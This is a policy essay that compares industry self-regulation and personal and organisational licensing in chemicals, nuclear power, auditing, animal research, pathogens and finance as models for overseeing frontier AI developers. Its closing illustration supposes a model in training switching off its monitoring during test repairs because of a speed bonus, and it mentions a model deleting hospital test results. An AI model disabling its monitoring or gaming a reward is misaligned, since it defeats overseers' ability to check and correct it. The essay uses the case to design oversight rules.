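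The rise in wages and the fall in employment could also carry over to AI, though probably not to the same degree. A frontier developer that couldn't find enough licensed engineers might give more work to AI agents, which don't need licenses. Economists have long worried that licensing drives customers to cheaper and worse substitutes. In AI, the employer could make that substitution quickly, unless the law required a licensed person to approve the agents' work.

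Kleiner and Soltas's overall loss of 12% is much less relevant here, because AI can harm people who never chose the developer. A patient whose test results disappear did not choose the model that deleted them, and a cyberattack could affect millions of people who had never heard of the company. Suppose licensing costs $500 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 4% to 3%, the same proportional reduction as in the exam example. The expected saving is $1 billion a year, twice the cost, but only if the exam can detect carelessness.

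Waiting for a second incident before suspending someone looks much worse when the first might be a catastrophe, so a board for frontier AI would have to act on near misses and broken rules. In the Thursday case, it could discipline someone for releasing a model with an unexplained fault in its monitoring, even if no hospital had lost any data.

The exam example also assumes that people work alone. Anderson and colleagues chose early midwifery because one attendant usually had sole responsibility for a birth, which made the effect of her training easy to measure. Frontier models come from large teams, and one careless person may be enough to cause a failure. If 5% of developers are careless, a random team of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The exam lowers the careless share to 2.3% (20 of the remaining 875 developers), but the chance is still about 90%.

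The exam helps much more if the company needs only one licensed person to approve the team's work. It then lowers the chance that the approver is careless from 5% to 2.3%. A careful approver would still be of limited use in a badly run company, which may be why reactor operators and Britain's animal researchers need personal licenses and work at sites that must also be licensed.

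## Does self-regulation make an industry safer?

An industry body can put pressure on a badly run company, while a licensed engineer who works there usually can't. Results have varied among American industries that relied on such bodies. The chemical industry's program had almost no penalties, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear plants became much safer under an industry body backed by a strong regulator. Audit firms reviewed one another until Congress created a public board to oversee them in response to the Enron scandal.

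### Chemicals: a program without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every American chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived near a plant. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program that all its members had to join.

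Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how large the reduction should be. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

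Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report that its chief executive signed, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law limited its use of other penalties. Its main method, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", was to hold meetings where the leading companies could embarrass the slow ones.

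#### Pollution

To compare members with nonmembers, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

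The companies that joined at the start polluted more than similar companies that didn't. After 1990, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The industry cut its emissions by nearly half over the period. In one of King and Lenox's models, nonmembers' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by about 2.

This doesn't prove that the program slowed its members' progress. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little power to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier.

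In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for companies choosing whether to join the program. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, they wrote in an earlier draft that local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join. That would bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the program, but the pressure would not otherwise make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

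They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase that large would cancel roughly four years of progress. One possible reason is that membership made dirty companies look clean, which eased some of the outside pressure on them.

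The size of this estimate is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no significant effect. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. Together, the two papers make it unlikely that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but they leave more doubt about whether it made pollution worse.

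#### Accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three.

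That figure is probably too high. The economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. Some gap is expected because members tended to run more hazardous plants, but the main estimate implies that without the program their rate would have been 4.31, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result was also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the program had no significant effect on fatal accidents.

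When the economists matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. They valued the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance costs, and managers can prevent many explosions by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the company may gain nothing from reducing legal emissions.

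By the same reasoning, a voluntary body for frontier AI would probably do more to stop people stealing models than to stop customers misusing them. A developer whose model is stolen loses an asset that was expensive to train, but if a customer uses the model to plan a crime, strangers suffer most of the harm.

These studies cover years when outsiders did not have to check members' work. In 2002, the industry responded to King and Lenox by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and required outside verification of a new security program, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In 2005, it made independent certification compulsory for all members, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some credit for the program's improvement, citing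 a federal report that described his research with Lenox as playing a direct role.

### Nuclear power: inspection by colleagues

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the chief executives of the nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the president's commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The executives feared that another accident at any plant could lead the government to close them all. Joseph Rees (1994) titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

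INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who spend a week or two watching operators run the control room and mechanics make repairs. They compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the law requires.

INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it discusses them with the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where an executive whose plant gets a 4 has to face colleagues whose businesses he is putting at risk. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the utility money.

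INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The two bodies can reinforce each other, as they did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators, who held personal federal licenses, had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a damning report on the company's senior management, and the top executives left within months. INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore while the plant was closed and losing money.

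#### How much did INPO contribute?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. These shutdowns usually mean that something has gone wrong. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

Rees, who drew on well over 100 interviews, gives INPO much of the credit. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes one problem INPO had to solve. Before 1979, many utility executives saw a nuclear plant as much like a coal plant, paid attention only to its output, and left the difficult daily work to others. Making those executives answer to one another for safety could well have changed how they ran their plants.

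But the government also made more rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the NRC's reforms as well as the industry's own. Over the same years, operators gained experience and engineers redesigned confusing control rooms. Utilities also had a reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

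INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, but nobody can say by how much. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time, which left no outside group for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem in studying concentrated industries. Interviews can show why an executive replaced a plant manager, but not how many accidents would have happened without INPO.

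The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator behind INPO, was also less reliable than Rees's comparison to a gorilla suggests. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still missing at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues "resolved" as early as 1978. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

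### Auditing: personal licenses and peer review

Auditors check whether a company's published accounts are accurate. Long before the Enron scandal, accountants in the United States needed a personal license from a state board to sign these audits, and getting the license required an exam and practical experience.

Auditors also regulated themselves. From the late 1970s, their national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, ran a program in which accounting firms with public clients reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. Auditing therefore combined personal licenses with industry self-regulation, the arrangement many people would suggest for AI.

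Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, and the partner in charge of the audit was a licensed accountant. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, another of the five, Deloitte & Touche, gave Andersen's quality controls a clean review. With so few large firms, each knew that one of the others would soon review it.

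Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions, objected to the way Enron accounted for several transactions. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from advising on the Enron audit.

Bass's case weakens the argument that a license lets an employee refuse an unsafe order. He had professional standards to cite and senior colleagues who knew his views, but the firm could still give the decision to someone else. A state board could discipline individual accountants after a complaint, but it did not routinely inspect large firms' audits or stop those firms from depending on a client's fees.

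#### A public board over the firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended more than 50 years of self-regulation in American auditing, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC appoints and supervises. Accountants may hold only two of its five seats. Most of its money comes from a fee on public companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects.

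The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. It can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing public companies. Accountants still need state licenses, but Congress added regular inspections of their firms by people who don't work for a competitor, which licensing had not provided.

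Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more as a result of the new inspections. When a company announces an unexpected profit, its share price should react more strongly if investors believe the figures. In *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett compared companies that the inspections had already reached with companies still waiting. The timing depended on a company's auditor, the end of its financial year and the inspectors' schedule. Share prices reacted significantly more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections began.

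Because of this staggered timing, other reforms that took effect everywhere at once are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers measured investors' confidence, which could rise even if the audits didn't improve. An AI regulator could likewise raise confidence in models without making them safer, and a hospital that trusted an approved model too much might stop checking the model's output.

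#### The board in 2026

The PCAOB has become smaller and friendlier to the firms it oversees. The SEC has removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took over in January 2026 after four decades at Ernst & Young, which the PCAOB oversees. The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and the PCAOB plans to have 47 fewer staff, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*.

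In September the board weakened a new standard for firms' quality controls after the firms complained about its cost. The original version would have required the largest firms to have an outsider check those controls. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board voted unanimously for the changes, although Accounting Today quotes one member, George Botic, objecting to the complete removal of the outside check. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December. Until then, the board still uses quality control standards that the accountants' own association wrote before 2002, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*.

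Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. Inspectors could cover more that way, but the approach, like an ISO/IEC 42001 inspection of an AI developer, can miss a fault that the company's own procedure has underrated.

It is too early to call these changes regulatory capture. Logothetis told an advisory group in April that his approach might mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). A board member who wanted deeper budget cuts noted in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that, in early results for 2024 and 2025, inspectors found fewer serious faults. Either better audits or more lenient inspections could explain the decline.

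### Which conditions hold in frontier AI?

King's article for the Tuck School lists features that effective programs tend to share, including an outside threat that makes members follow the rules and impartial checks on whether they do. The comparison below adds a condition from the nuclear case, that one member's accident hurts the others.

| | Chemicals before 2002 | Nuclear power since 1979 | Auditing before 2002 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
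|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one member's failure hurt the others? | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, because the government might close their plants | Partly, but competitors gain clients | Partly, but competitors gain customers |
| What penalties does the industry body have? | Expulsion, which it never used | Bad ratings, which raise premiums, and reports to the NRC | Critical reviews, but rarely for large firms | The Frontier Model Forum has almost none |
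| Who inspects members? | Members assess themselves | INPO staff and other utilities' experts | Another accounting firm | Outsiders whom the developer invites |
| Can a regulator step in? | Yes, but not to enforce the program | Yes, by closing a plant | Yes, but without regular inspections | Only by improvising at the federal level |

#### Shared exposure

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when a failure hurts a whole industry, each company is tempted to let the others pay for preventing it. The utilities overcame this fairly easily because there were few of them and regulation limited competition between them. An engineer from Ohio could help a plant in Georgia without his employer losing any customers.

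There are also few frontier developers, but they compete much more like accounting firms. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients moved to its competitors. If one developer's model deleted a hospital's test results, another developer might win the hospital's next contract. After a catastrophe, however, governments would probably restrict every developer's models. Developers therefore have a strong reason to help one another prevent catastrophes, but less reason to help with ordinary faults.

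A shared reputation can also lead an industry to spend money on its image instead of safety. King and Lenox point out that a trade association, unlike a fishing community that has to protect its fish, can protect its members by changing public opinion of them. An AI industry body could likewise publish reassuring reports without making any model safer.

#### Penalties that a regulator would use

A penalty that would destroy a company is hard to use when an industry has only a few companies. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which gave officials good reason not to put another out of business. A government would probably hesitate to close a frontier developer too, especially if hospitals and banks depended on its models.

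Closing one reactor, by contrast, costs the utility a great deal of money but usually leaves it in business. The nearest equivalent in AI would be suspending one model while the developer keeps selling its older ones. The developer in the hospital case would have taken that threat seriously, because its sales department had promised customers the new model.

#### Inspectors who know enough

King and Lenox conclude that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", who can judge a company's work and have no stake in the result. INPO gets much of its expertise by borrowing staff from other utilities. A frontier developer would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineer watch a training run, because the engineer could take home ideas worth billions of dollars. An AI body would need its own inspectors, or independent testers such as METR, and rules to stop them from going straight to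 work for a competitor.

Outsiders would also need figures that companies couldn't choose. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because federal law required both members and nonmembers to report their emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no similar public inventory. If developers had to report every serious fault and the number of tests they had run, inspectors could at least compare how often each company's models failed.

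#### A regulator in reserve

The federal government can already threaten frontier developers, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. But such a threat encourages safety only if careful developers can expect better treatment than careless ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors and published rules, so a utility knew roughly what could get its plant closed. A frontier developer can't know what would trigger the next restriction, so it may decide that good relations with the White House matter more than another month of testing.

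Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew that a bad report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, so INPO rarely had to make one. Today, if the Frontier Model Forum reported a reckless member, no federal agency would have clear legal power to stop a model release.

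## How do other hazardous fields combine personal licenses with oversight of organizations?

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, can stop an animal experiment by suspending the license of the researcher, the project or the laboratory. No American agency has such clear legal power over the release of AI models. Other hazardous fields divide permissions differently. In the United States, scientists who handle dangerous pathogens must pass a security check, reactor operators must pass an exam on the plant where they work, and stockbrokers must register with an industry body. In British finance, regulators approve senior executives, who then answer personally for defined parts of their firms.

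### Animal research in Britain

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 is the closest precedent for licensing AI researchers because it applies to research whether or not anyone will sell the result. A doctoral student needs the same permissions as a scientist at a drug company. Sharma's plan, by contrast, would exempt AI research laboratories.

The Act sets a low threshold, covering work on living vertebrates, and on cephalopods such as octopuses, that may cause at least as much pain or distress as a properly given injection. Vet Times' *Animal testing action demanded as report reveals species increases* (2026) reports 2.54 million procedures in Great Britain in 2025.

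#### The researcher

Anyone who carries out one of these procedures needs a personal license. Under the Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA)* (2024), applicants must be at least 18, have five school exam passes including a biological science (or equivalent), and complete training in the work they plan to do. A training officer at the applicant's laboratory must endorse the application. The Home Office checks all this and aims to decide within 20 working days.

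The license lists the types of animal the holder may work with and the categories of procedure she may perform, from minor procedures without sedation to surgery under general anesthetic. A new holder works under supervision until the training officer and the project's leader judge her competent in each technique. The government therefore checks her paperwork but leaves the assessment of her skill to people who can watch her work.

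The license has no expiry date, but the Home Office reviews it at least every five years. She can normally use it at any licensed laboratory in the country. It also gives her duties that she can't hand to her employer. She must tell the project's leader immediately if an animal seems likely to suffer more than the project allows. If an animal is in severe distress that nothing can relieve, she must make sure it is killed painlessly, and a professor who wants more data can't lawfully tell her to wait.

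Unlicensed assistants may do tasks that take no technical skill. For example, they may press the button that gives an animal a preset dose of radiation, but may not make or close a surgical cut. The license holder remains responsible for what the assistant does. An AI law could apply the same rule to AI agents, letting them start an approved test but not change what it measures.

#### The project

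The experiment itself needs a project license, which lasts up to five years. The Home Office grants it to one named person, never to a company or research group, and doesn't recognize deputies. The license resembles model approval in AI, with a named person responsible.

The applicant describes the purpose, the procedures, the number of animals and the harm she expects them to suffer. She also sets points at which she will end a procedure early. An ethical review body at the laboratory considers the plan first. The body must include a vet and a scientist, and the Home Office expects it to seek members from outside. Government inspectors, who are all qualified doctors or vets, then weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit of the research. They have 40 working days, or 55 for a complex project. They also classify the expected severity of each series of procedures, which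 limits how much suffering the license allows.

Because experiments can turn out in unexpected ways, the license comes with a reporting rule. If the animals suffer more than it permits, or seem likely to, the project's leader must notify the regulator within 72 hours, according to the Home Office's *Research and testing using animals*. A similar rule could work for AI training. Developers can't predict everything a model will learn, but they could say in advance which results would make them stop and report.

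#### The laboratory

The research site needs an establishment license, which a company, a university or an individual can hold. The license lists the approved rooms and names the people responsible for compliance, daily animal care, information, training and veterinary advice. The vet and the care officer must declare any financial interest in the research. If either has a substantial interest in a project's outcome, the laboratory should find someone else to oversee that project.

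If the Home Office suspends an establishment's license, all the personal and project licenses there immediately become invalid. A careful researcher can therefore lose months of work because her employer ran the building badly. But the rule also makes it much harder for a laboratory to blame one junior scientist and carry on.

#### Losing permission

Working without any one of the three licenses is a crime. A project's leader also commits an offense if she knowingly lets someone under her control go beyond what the project license allows. For lesser breaches, the Home Office can send a reprimand, order retraining, add conditions, or suspend or revoke a license. A license holder who objects can put her case to a legally qualified person, whose report the Home Office must consider but needn't follow. If animals need urgent protection, the Home Office can suspend a license for up to three months.

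In practice the penalties are mild. At the end of 2024 there were 13,311 personal licenses, 2,315 project licenses and 134 licensed establishments, according to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*. The regulator confirmed 146 breaches that year and only gave advice in 110 of them. It also sent 36 letters of reprimand and two compliance notices, and the report lists no suspensions or revocations among its remedies.

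The regulator found very few of the breaches through its own checks. Audits found four, while laboratories reported 101 themselves and another 36 emerged from the notices that project leaders must send when an experiment exceeds its limits. Before 2021, inspectors aimed to visit every establishment at least once a year, often without warning, according to the older guidance. In 2024 the regulator audited 68 establishments, about half of the total, and only ten of the audits were unannounced.

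In *Launch a public inquiry into the regulation of animal experimentation*, a September 2026 petition to Parliament, Peter Egan complains that oversight relies heavily on self-reporting, and the regulator's figures support him. He also says that nobody has been fined or prosecuted for breaking the Act in ten years. The regulator regards self-reporting as a sign of a healthy laboratory, and laboratories may well report so much because the responses are mild. But the regulator will learn least about laboratories that prefer to hide their mistakes.

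The breaches also show why the Act needs more than one type of license. In 68 cases, people failed to follow the project license, often because they hadn't understood it. Only 11 cases involved a missing or inadequate personal license. The largest case began with a fault in a building's climate controls, which no researcher's exam would have prevented. The fault exposed 13,952 mice and 1,625 rats to the wrong temperature or humidity, though only five animals suffered noticeably.

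The regulator does all this with about 34 full-time staff, about 12 of them inspectors. License fees cover its budget of £4.9 million. An AI version would cost more. Thomas expects AI engineers to command salaries of about $1 million, and at that rate 12 inspectors alone would cost nearly twice the British regulator's whole budget.

### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

American scientists need personal approval for access to "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list that includes anthrax and Ebola. The approval is meant to keep these materials away from people who might misuse them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. Unlike with an ordinary personal license, the government doesn't test the scientists' skill.

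The scientist's employer must first register with the government and name a "responsible official", who has to pass the same check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, the employer then identifies the staff with a legitimate need for access. Each of them sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for conditions that Congress has written into law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access.

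According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, people without approval, such as repair technicians, may enter the laboratory only if they can't get at the pathogens, and an approved person should escort them. The government can withdraw approval from anyone who later meets one of the disqualifying conditions. At least under earlier versions of the application form, approval didn't transfer to a new employer, so scientists who changed jobs had to repeat the whole check.

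A database search finds only what somebody has recorded. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. He had no known criminal record, so a search would probably have cleared him. For the most dangerous agents, the government now also requires employers to assess a person's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. The CDC publishes guidance for laboratories on how to do this. Colleagues may notice threats or erratic behavior long before the police do.

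In AI, a check like this would suit the fairly small number of people who can copy an unreleased model's weights or switch off its safeguards. It would not have helped in the hospital case, because all five people were honest.

### Nuclear reactor operators

Anyone who works the controls of an American power reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the company that runs the plant needs its own license. NRC regulations call the operator the "licensee" and the company the "facility licensee".

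An operator applies to the NRC's regional office for the plant where she hopes to work. According to the NRC's *licensing process*, she must meet education and experience guidelines from the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which belongs to the industry's own institute. Her employer must certify that she has completed its training. She must also have a medical examination before taking a written exam and an operating test.

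Much of the exam concerns the operator's particular plant. For senior operators, the questions draw on the plant's safety report, manuals, procedures and past incidents, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The company may write, supervise and mark the written exam itself, but the NRC judges the exam by its own published standards, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

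A nuclear reactor operator's license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lasts six years. To renew it, the operator must show roughly how many hours she has operated the plant, and her employer must confirm that she has completed its refresher program, according to the eCFR. The NRC can suspend or revoke the license if she breaks its rules. The license also ends when she leaves the company, because passing an exam on one control room doesn't prove that she can run another.

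That last rule removes much of the independence that Sharma wants a license to provide. An operator who falls out with her employer can lose her job and her license together, although federal law forbids the company to punish her for raising a safety concern. But she has real authority while on duty. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's license conditions if public safety immediately requires it.

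Frontier models change too often for an exam this specific, but the computing systems that train and run them change more slowly. A developer could test whether the engineer on duty knows how to cut off a model's internet access, where the logs are, and whom to call in an overnight emergency.

### Stockbrokers

Reactor operators get their licenses from a government agency, but American stockbrokers get theirs from FINRA, the supervised self-regulatory organization that most AI proposals copy. Brokers who sell securities to the public must pass a general exam and usually a second one for their kind of work. They must also submit fingerprints and disclose any criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and customer complaints. A felony conviction in the previous ten years generally disqualifies them.

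A brokerage firm that belongs to FINRA must sponsor a stockbroker's registration and supervise her work, and FINRA inspects the firm. Her registration ends when she leaves the firm, which then has 30 days to tell FINRA why she left. If another firm sponsors her within two years, she normally doesn't have to retake the exams. FINRA can fine her, suspend her or bar her from the industry, and she can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Anyone can look up her record on a free public website.

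Some financial advisers with a record of misconduct keep working despite an exam, a public record and an SRO that can end careers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

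About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The rehired advisers tended to move to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records, and they earned about 10% less.

Their measure of misconduct includes customer complaints that ended in a settlement, and a firm may sometimes settle a weak complaint to save legal costs. That probably adds some innocent advisers to the 7%, but such settlements can't easily explain why the same people appear so often. Every firm that hired these advisers could see the public record, and some were evidently not deterred by it.

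Personal licensing helps oversee people who change employers only if the licensing body acts on their records. FINRA, for example, could bar more brokers who repeatedly break the rules, or inspect firms more often when they hire such brokers. A self-regulatory organization that licensed AI safety officers would also need to record employers' complaints separately from findings of misconduct. Otherwise, a complaint could count against an officer who had rightly delayed a release.

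### Senior managers in British finance

FINRA's system is aimed mainly at people who deal with customers, while Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime starts with a firm's senior managers. It replaced the Approved Persons Regime, under which regulators approved people for particular jobs but often couldn't tell who was responsible for a failure. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a parliamentary commission on the financial crisis complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The new regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

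A British financial firm needs its own authorization to operate. Before it appoints a chief executive, a head of compliance or another senior manager, it must check that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then get approval from the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority. Each application includes a written statement of the manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator proves that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, the regulator can fine her, withdraw her approval or ban her from the industry.

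The next layer of staff, such as traders and mortgage advisers, don't need a regulator's approval, but their firm must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs. Basic rules of conduct apply to nearly everyone else, but not to support staff such as cleaners and receptionists. A firm that hires for a senior or certified role must ask for references covering the past six years, which makes it harder for a banker to hide past misconduct by changing firms.

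One banking case is quite close to what might happen in AI. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that wasn't ready, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Another company had built and run the platform, but Abarca was responsible for supervising it, and the regulator found that he had not properly checked whether the supplier was ready.

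A similar duty would have suited the Irregular evaluations, where nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for checking the contractor's test environment. But the penalty came five years after the failure, and the regulators have brought few such cases against individuals. Most of the benefit probably comes from the written statements of responsibility.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators opened consultations on reforming the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. The Treasury proposed to take the certification rules out of legislation, so that regulators could write lighter ones, and to reduce the number of senior roles that need approval in advance. The regulators proposed to give firms more time to apply when a manager leaves unexpectedly. None of these proposals would abolish the personal responsibility of senior managers. The complaints were mainly about waiting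 for approvals and repeating annual paperwork, so an AI regime would do well to minimize both.

### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Who needs permission | Main check | Who issues it | What the employer must hold | How a person can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British animal research | Anyone who carries out a procedure, plus a leader for each project | Training for the person, harm and benefit for the project | Home Office | An establishment license | Suspension or revocation, or suspension of the establishment |
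| US pathogens | Anyone with access to a listed agent | Criminal, immigration and security records | CDC or Department of Agriculture | A registration | Meeting one of the legal bars |
| US reactors | Anyone who works the controls | Health and skill on one plant | NRC | An operating license | Leaving the plant, or breaking the rules |
| US stockbrokers | Anyone who sells securities to the public | Exams and past conduct | FINRA, under the SEC | Membership of FINRA | Leaving without a new sponsor, or suspension or a bar |
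| British senior managers | Holders of listed senior jobs | Honesty, competence and financial soundness | Financial regulators | An authorization | Withdrawal of approval, or a ban |

In all five regimes, both the individual and the employer need permission. Only the animal regime also requires approval of each piece of work, and this would matter most for a training run.

### An illustration: three licenses for one training run

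Suppose a government adapted the British animal law to frontier AI, and a developer wanted to spend ten weeks training a model to repair hospital computer networks.

The company already has an establishment license, which lists two data centers and names the people responsible for compliance, security, training and independent evaluation. The head of evaluation has the vet's role, so her bonus can't depend on when a model is released. Fourteen people hold personal licenses because they choose training data, design rewards, judge test results or can change the model's access to other systems. Sixty unlicensed people and several hundred AI agents work under their direction. The agents may run approved tests but may not alter a reward.

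Anita Rao, who leads the project, applies for the project license in her own name. She describes the model's purpose, the computing power it will use and the tools it will have. She commits to keeping the model on an isolated practice network and to pausing the run if it switches off its monitoring in more than one in 1,000 repairs. The company's review body, which has two outside members, asks how she will know whether the model exceeds that rate. Her team had planned 200 test repairs, but a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 200 about four times out of five. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below the limit, she would need about 3,000 repairs without a failure. She changes the plan, and the inspectors approve it after seven weeks.

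The application doesn't fix every technical setting, because a research team may adjust a training run every day. The Home Office warns that needlessly precise project licenses are a common cause of breaches. Rao can change the learning rate without an amendment, but she needs one before she connects the model to a real hospital.

In the sixth week, the model switches off its monitoring in four of the first 200 test repairs. The evaluator would have rated this "minor" on the company's scale, but the rate is 20 times the limit, so the scale no longer matters. She tells Rao that afternoon. Rao pauses the run and notifies the regulator the next morning, well within 72 hours. Her team takes 12 days to trace the fault to the shortened recordings and the speed bonus. They replace the recordings, remove the bonus and restart from an earlier version of the model.

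If Rao had ignored the result, she would have committed an offence. If the executive had replaced her with someone more compliant, the new leader would have needed the regulator's approval and been bound by the same limit. Ordering training to continue without that approval would have put the establishment license at risk, along with every other project in both data centers.

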